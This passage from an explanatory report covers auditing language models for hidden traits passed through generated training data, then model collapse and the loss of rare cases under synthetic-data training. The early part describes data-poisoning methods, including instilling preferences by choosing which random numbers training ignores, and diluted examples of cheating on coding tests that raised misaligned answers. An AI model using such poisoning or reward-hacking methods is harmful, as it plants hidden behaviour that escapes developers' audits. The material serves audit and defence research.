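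On single tokens, attribution usually did worse than a method that looks for divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. But that method requires several such teachers for comparison, and in practice an auditor has only the suspect one. Attribution doesn't require several teachers, though the auditor still has to guess the favourite animal first.

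**STIFLE**, the method that Egan and colleagues developed, starts without a guess. The auditor fine-tunes separate copies of the original model on several varied datasets from one teacher and compares the changes in their weights. Each task calls on different skills, so the changes connected with skill should vary, while the trait should push every copy in about the same way. The method calculates

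û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary. In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 in the trait direction, and by 5, 10 and 15 in a skill direction. The skill has the larger average, 10 against 2. After division by the variances, about 0.0067 and 16.7, the trait scores 300 and the skill 0.6.

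The auditor can then exaggerate the direction to see what it does. At moderately large settings, the models started mentioning the hidden animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing a suitable amount of the direction suppressed the preference with little effect on the intended task. But STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. It also assumes that the trait affects every dataset in a similar way, and Egan and colleagues have not tested traits that appear only under certain conditions.

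**The weight lens**, from Amjith and colleagues, needs only one student. It finds the words that the change in the student's weights makes more likely, and it identified the trait of nearly every student they tested. Those traits were all things with simple names, such as animals, colours and patterns, whereas a tendency to deceive might not show up as one obvious word.

Testing the teacher directly takes fewer resources, and Gisler and colleagues suggest it as a safeguard. It should reveal a trait that the teacher expresses openly, provided the tester asks about it, but the strength of the trait in the teacher only imperfectly predicts what the student will learn. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a love of bears by fine-tuning them on invented documents. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally biased but substantially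 reduced how much of the bias passed to their students.

Testing the teacher model can also fail because the trait may not come from a teacher model. In a preliminary research note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers and changed the models' favourite animals by choosing which numbers the training calculation would ignore. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the numbers themselves and would have to notice the pattern in which ones were ignored.

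**Comparing the student with one trained on a neutral teacher's data** directly measures whether the student picked up the trait. The two students differ only in whether their teacher had the trait, so the comparison accounts for changes that any training on number lists would cause. It works with any kind of data and whatever causes the effect, but it finds only behaviour that the tester measures.

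Whether a test detects the trait also depends on how the tester measures it. Nief and colleagues' results imply that a test can miss the trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. A tester who looks only at sampled answers can also miss it. In Amjith and colleagues' tests, students of an owl-hating teacher never named an owl as their favourite, yet they gave the word a higher probability than the original model did.

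Outside an experiment, the hardest part is finding a neutral teacher, a copy of the model without the trait. A researcher who added the trait with a system prompt can delete the prompt, but a developer who suspects an unknown trait in a finished model has no clean copy. An earlier version might serve, but it would differ in other ways too, so the developer could not tell which difference caused a gap between the two students.

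The comparison should also use the whole training mixture. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on coding tests, each with a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt and did not change under the ordinary one. A developer who had tested only a model trained on the cheating examples alone would have judged those examples harmless.

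## Rare cases lost when models are trained on model output

Training on generated data can unintentionally pass a teacher model's hidden traits to a student model, and it can also make the student less likely to produce rare cases. A generator tends to produce slightly too few rare cases, and a model trained on its output then produces fewer still. Researchers call this decline model collapse when it continues from one generation of models to the next. Despite this risk, developers who run short of human text, or who cannot share the records they hold, often assume that generated data can replace real data without changing what a model learns.

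### The 2024 experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The study used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

1. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and fine-tuned the model on them.
2. For each block, the model wrote the next 64 tokens. This gave a synthetic collection as large as the original.
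3. They fine-tuned the next model on the synthetic collection alone and had it write another.
4. They continued for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times.

Fine-tuning on the real articles cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). Training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, and perplexity rose only slightly, though these models also trained for ten passes instead of five. The quality of the text also declined, and when given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

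Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases in the original data, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles that data. They describe the damage as irreversible, but their results were milder than that suggests. Even a model whose score had worsened by 28 points predicted Wikipedia far better than one with no fine-tuning. The models searched for the most probable continuation, which favours common phrasing and so would add to the loss of rare cases. The prompts were real text, however, so some human content entered every generation, which would limit the loss.

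### How rare cases disappear

Sampling alone is enough to cause the loss, even if every model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose a generator fits a normal distribution to 100 real values, draws 100 new values from it, fits another normal distribution to those, and so on. If it estimates the variance by dividing by n, each estimate is on average 1/n too low. After t generations the expected variance is

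E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ₀².

With n = 100 and t = 50, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61% of the original. The loss is greatest at the extremes. If the mean stayed the same, values more than two original standard deviations above it would become four to five times rarer, and values more than three above it would become over 20 times rarer.

Dividing by n − 1 removes the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The expected variance now stays at its original value, but only because a few runs with very large variance raise the average. In a typical run, about 60% of the original variance is left after 50 generations.

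Categories can vanish completely. If a share π of people belong to a category, a sample of n people contains none of them with probability

(1 − π)ⁿ.

If 1% of people belong to a category, the chance that a sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A generator fitted only to that sample cannot restore the category, because its data contain no sign of it. If the category survives, it can be lost the same way in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and 73% after five. In the long run it is 99%, and in the other 1% of cases every record in the file ends up in the category.

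The expected number of cases matters more than the percentage. In a sample of 10,000, a category that includes 1% of people is almost certain to appear, while one that includes a single person in 10,000 is again missing 37% of the time. Carla, the only vet in the invented clinic, is in the same position whatever the clinic's size. If the generator preserves her record, it is among the easiest for a membership attack to find. Otherwise, it is among the first to disappear. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text, so common words last for a very long time even while rare ones are disappearing.

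### Keeping the real data

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues replaced all earlier data at every step. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that real data remain available after a model is trained. They compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated.

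The researchers trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when model-written stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The "real" stories were also written by models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tested whether later models preserved those stories, not human writing.

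They also proved a result for linear regression, where each model fits a line to data generated by the models before it. The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| What each model trains on | 10th model | 50th model | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | 10 | 50 | Grows without limit |
| Only the latest synthetic data, but more each time | 2.9 | 4.5 | Grows slowly without limit |
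| Real data plus all synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | Stays below 1.65 |

Each generation adds new random noise. Under replacement, that noise passes in full to the next model, and the errors add up. Under accumulation, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the training data, so its noise moves the fitted line by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645. The middle row shows that a larger file is not enough without the real data.

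Error can grow and still stay bounded, and some researchers set a stricter standard. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also studied regression and found that when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulation can only keep models from getting worse over the generations, not make them better.

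Other objections concern the proof's assumptions. It assumes that every generation adds the same amount of data, but the volume of generated text may grow much faster. It also assumes that every model trains on all the data accumulated so far. In *Position*, which shares two authors with the reply, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) consider it more realistic to assume that developers train on a sample of that data. Error seems to level off in that case too, but nobody had proved it when they wrote. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) still describe the exact minimum share of human data as an open question.

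The proof covers only average error, which is its most important limit for rare cases. This limit matters in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own test on photographs of faces. Under accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

### Mixing in fresh human text

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reran the OPT-125m experiment with two changes. The model wrote without a human prompt, and it sampled words at their natural frequencies instead of searching for the most likely text. Some lines of models also received new human text each generation. Perplexity started at 47, and the table shows the results after ten generations.

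| Share of fresh human text | Perplexity | Rare words still in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Even a small share of fresh text stopped the decline, but only after some loss. At 50% fresh text, perplexity was nearly back to normal, but one in nine rare words was still missing.

Le could predict the loss of rare words almost exactly from their frequencies in a much simpler model that only counts word sequences. Population geneticists use the same calculation for rare gene variants that die out by chance. With no fresh text, OPT-125m kept 59% of rare words, far more than the 33% the calculation predicted, probably because each generation restarted from Meta's original weights, which still held them. But restarting does not stop the decline. *SIGMA* (2026) reset its model to the same starting point in each of 50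 generations and found that the variety of its output still shrank, slowly but steadily.

Facts can also go out of date. Le describes the share q of facts that a line of models gets right as settling at

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) · s · (1 − u)),

where φ is the share of facts that fresh data supply in each generation, s is the chance that a fact survives copying, and u is the share of facts that change. Suppose fresh data supply 20%, copying is perfect and 5% of facts change each time. Then q is 0.2/0.24, or 83%, and the models give outdated answers to the other 17%. In Le's test with 2,000 invented facts, accuracy fell and outdated answers became more common as the facts changed faster, much as the formula predicts. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights remembered more when nothing changed, but carried more outdated facts when something did.

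He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, ran similar loops on medical data, mostly with no real data after the first generation. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in a sample of generated radiology reports. In generated chest X-rays, the share of female patients fell from 47% to 31%. When a model trained on its predecessor's reports wrote reports on real X-rays, it wrongly reported nothing acute in 40% of cases with a critical finding, up from 13%.

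In one analysis, the report-writing model detected a collapsed lung in only 30% of the patients who had one. In another, the same model reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. These results can hardly both be true, so the exact rates may not be reliable, although the direction of the other results fits the theory.

Mixing real images into the training data helped unevenly. With 25% real images, the distribution of patients' ages was as distorted as with none. The balance between men and women was closest to the original at 50%, and the age distribution was closest at 75%. A publisher who chose a proportion by checking only one group could still lose another group from the data.

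### Filtering by a verifier

Developers usually have a verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, reject poor examples before they train on a model's output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that this filtering can improve a model at first, but that repeated rounds pull it towards whatever the verifier treats as correct.

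Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's belief centres on 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and that belief. A poor model that starts at 14 moves to 12.5, then 11.75, and ends near 11, so its error falls from 4 to about 1. A good model that starts at 9.5 improves to 10.25 in the first round, but then moves to 10.6 and 10.8 and also ends near 11, so its error doubles from 0.5 to about 1. A developer who stopped testing after the first round would conclude that the filter worked.

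They then tested filtering on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model that summarised news stories. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of generated summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, but it made no progress without the filter. Because the filter used the human-written summaries, the experiment shows that filtering can pass on information from real data, not that it makes real data unnecessary.

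A filter can also speed up the loss of rare cases. When Yi and colleagues filtered generated images of handwritten digits, they kept the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because the digits that were easiest to draw would otherwise have dominated. Within each digit, the filter still rejected unusual shapes more often than common ones.

Le measured the effect of several filters on the word-counting model. After 12 generations without fresh text or a filter, 20% of the rare words in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* remained. With a filter that kept the text a model trained on real sentences rated most plausible, only 2% remained. A filter that favoured rare words regardless of where they appeared kept 56%, but it raised perplexity well above the level without a filter.

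He and colleagues had more success with a filter that kept the synthetic reports closest to real ones and prioritized unusual real reports. With 25% real data, the filter more than doubled the number of different words in the output, though only from 43 to 93.

### How far the warnings have held

Most of these experiments repeat the loop many times with small models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) instead tested a single round at a larger scale. They trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to three billion parameters, on mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same average error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%.

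Invented textbook chapters did worse than rephrased pages. Used alone, they gave a notably higher error than web text, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks also did worse than web text. This may be because a rephrased page keeps the content of a real one, whereas a textbook chapter written from a few keywords contains only what the generator had already learned. Rephrased text from a more capable model, with 70 billion parameters, was no better for training than text from one with eight billion.

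The prediction that any synthetic data would harm a model's average performance has therefore proved wrong, at least for one round of training on a good mixture. But the mechanism that Shumailov and colleagues described has appeared wherever researchers recreated its conditions. It is still unclear how often those conditions occur outside experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of collapse, which explains some of the disagreement. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error, because developers keep their real data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but say nobody knows how many or how fast. Kang and colleagues did not test subgroups, so their results do not show this either.

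### Why average scores can miss the loss

An average score gives a rare group almost no weight. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, and 1% of the questions concern patients with a rare disease. After training on synthetic data, it answers 81% of the other questions correctly but only 20% of those about the rare disease. Its overall score rises from 80% to 80.4%.

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern after repeatedly retraining GPT-2, a small older model, on its own text. Over the first two generations, the model's perplexity on real text improved from 30.9 to 23.0, while its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its predictions, fell from 3.48 to 2.64. Perplexity began to rise only in the third generation and reached 208 by the tenth.

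A model that predicts better should also be more certain, so lower entropy is not always a fault. But in a well-calibrated model, entropy should roughly equal the logarithm of perplexity. The two roughly matched at the start, when the logarithm was 3.43. After two generations, the logarithm was 3.14 but the entropy was 2.64, so the model had become more certain than its accuracy justified. These results come from one researcher and small models, but medical data gave similar contradictions.

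| Experiment | Reassuring figure | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang: GPT-2 with 10% real text, ten generations | Perplexity slightly better, 30.9 to 29.7 | Entropy down from 3.48 to 2.21 |
| He and colleagues: GPT-2 on radiology reports, fourth generation | Perplexity on real reports of 8 with 25% real data, against 212 with none | Only 43 different words in the output, against 62 with none |
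| He and colleagues: Qwen3-8B on eye-clinic notes, four generations | Different words up from 11,195 to 37,456 | Terms for types of glaucoma down by 79% |

The last row shows that even a measure of variety can mislead. The model's vocabulary more than tripled because it added irrelevant words while losing the words a doctor needs.

### Checks that would reveal it

An auditor has to decide in advance which groups and categories matter, and count each one separately. For the eye clinic, these would include every type of glaucoma and combinations such as young women with a rare type, since a file can have the right numbers of women and of rare cases but no women among those cases. The test of the finished model should use the same list and report a separate score for each group.

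Files must contain enough members of a rare group to show a change in its share. If the share falls from 1% to 0.5%, files of 10,000 records from before and after the drop should contain about 100 and 50 members, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about 12. In files of 1,000 records, the expected counts are 10 and 5, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

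For categories too rare to count one by one, the auditor can measure coverage, the share of them that appear at all. The auditor has to compare this share with that of real data, because real samples miss rare categories too. If 1,000 categories each occur once on average in a file of a given size, a real sample of that size would contain about 632 of them, give or take 15. A synthetic file with 620 would be no cause for concern, but one with 500 would be missing more categories than chance would explain.

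However, testing whether a condition still appears in a model's output does not show whether the model is accurate. A model that reports a collapsed lung in almost every X-ray would pass any such test. The auditor therefore also needs real cases with known answers, and must check how often the model is right about each group.

The real data for these comparisons should be recent and come from people. Comparing the output with old records can show that a rare disease has disappeared, but not that the recommended treatment has changed since the generator learned it. A comparison sample that already contains generated text may lack the same rare cases as the synthetic data being tested, and Shumailov and colleagues warned that nobody knew how to track such text at scale.
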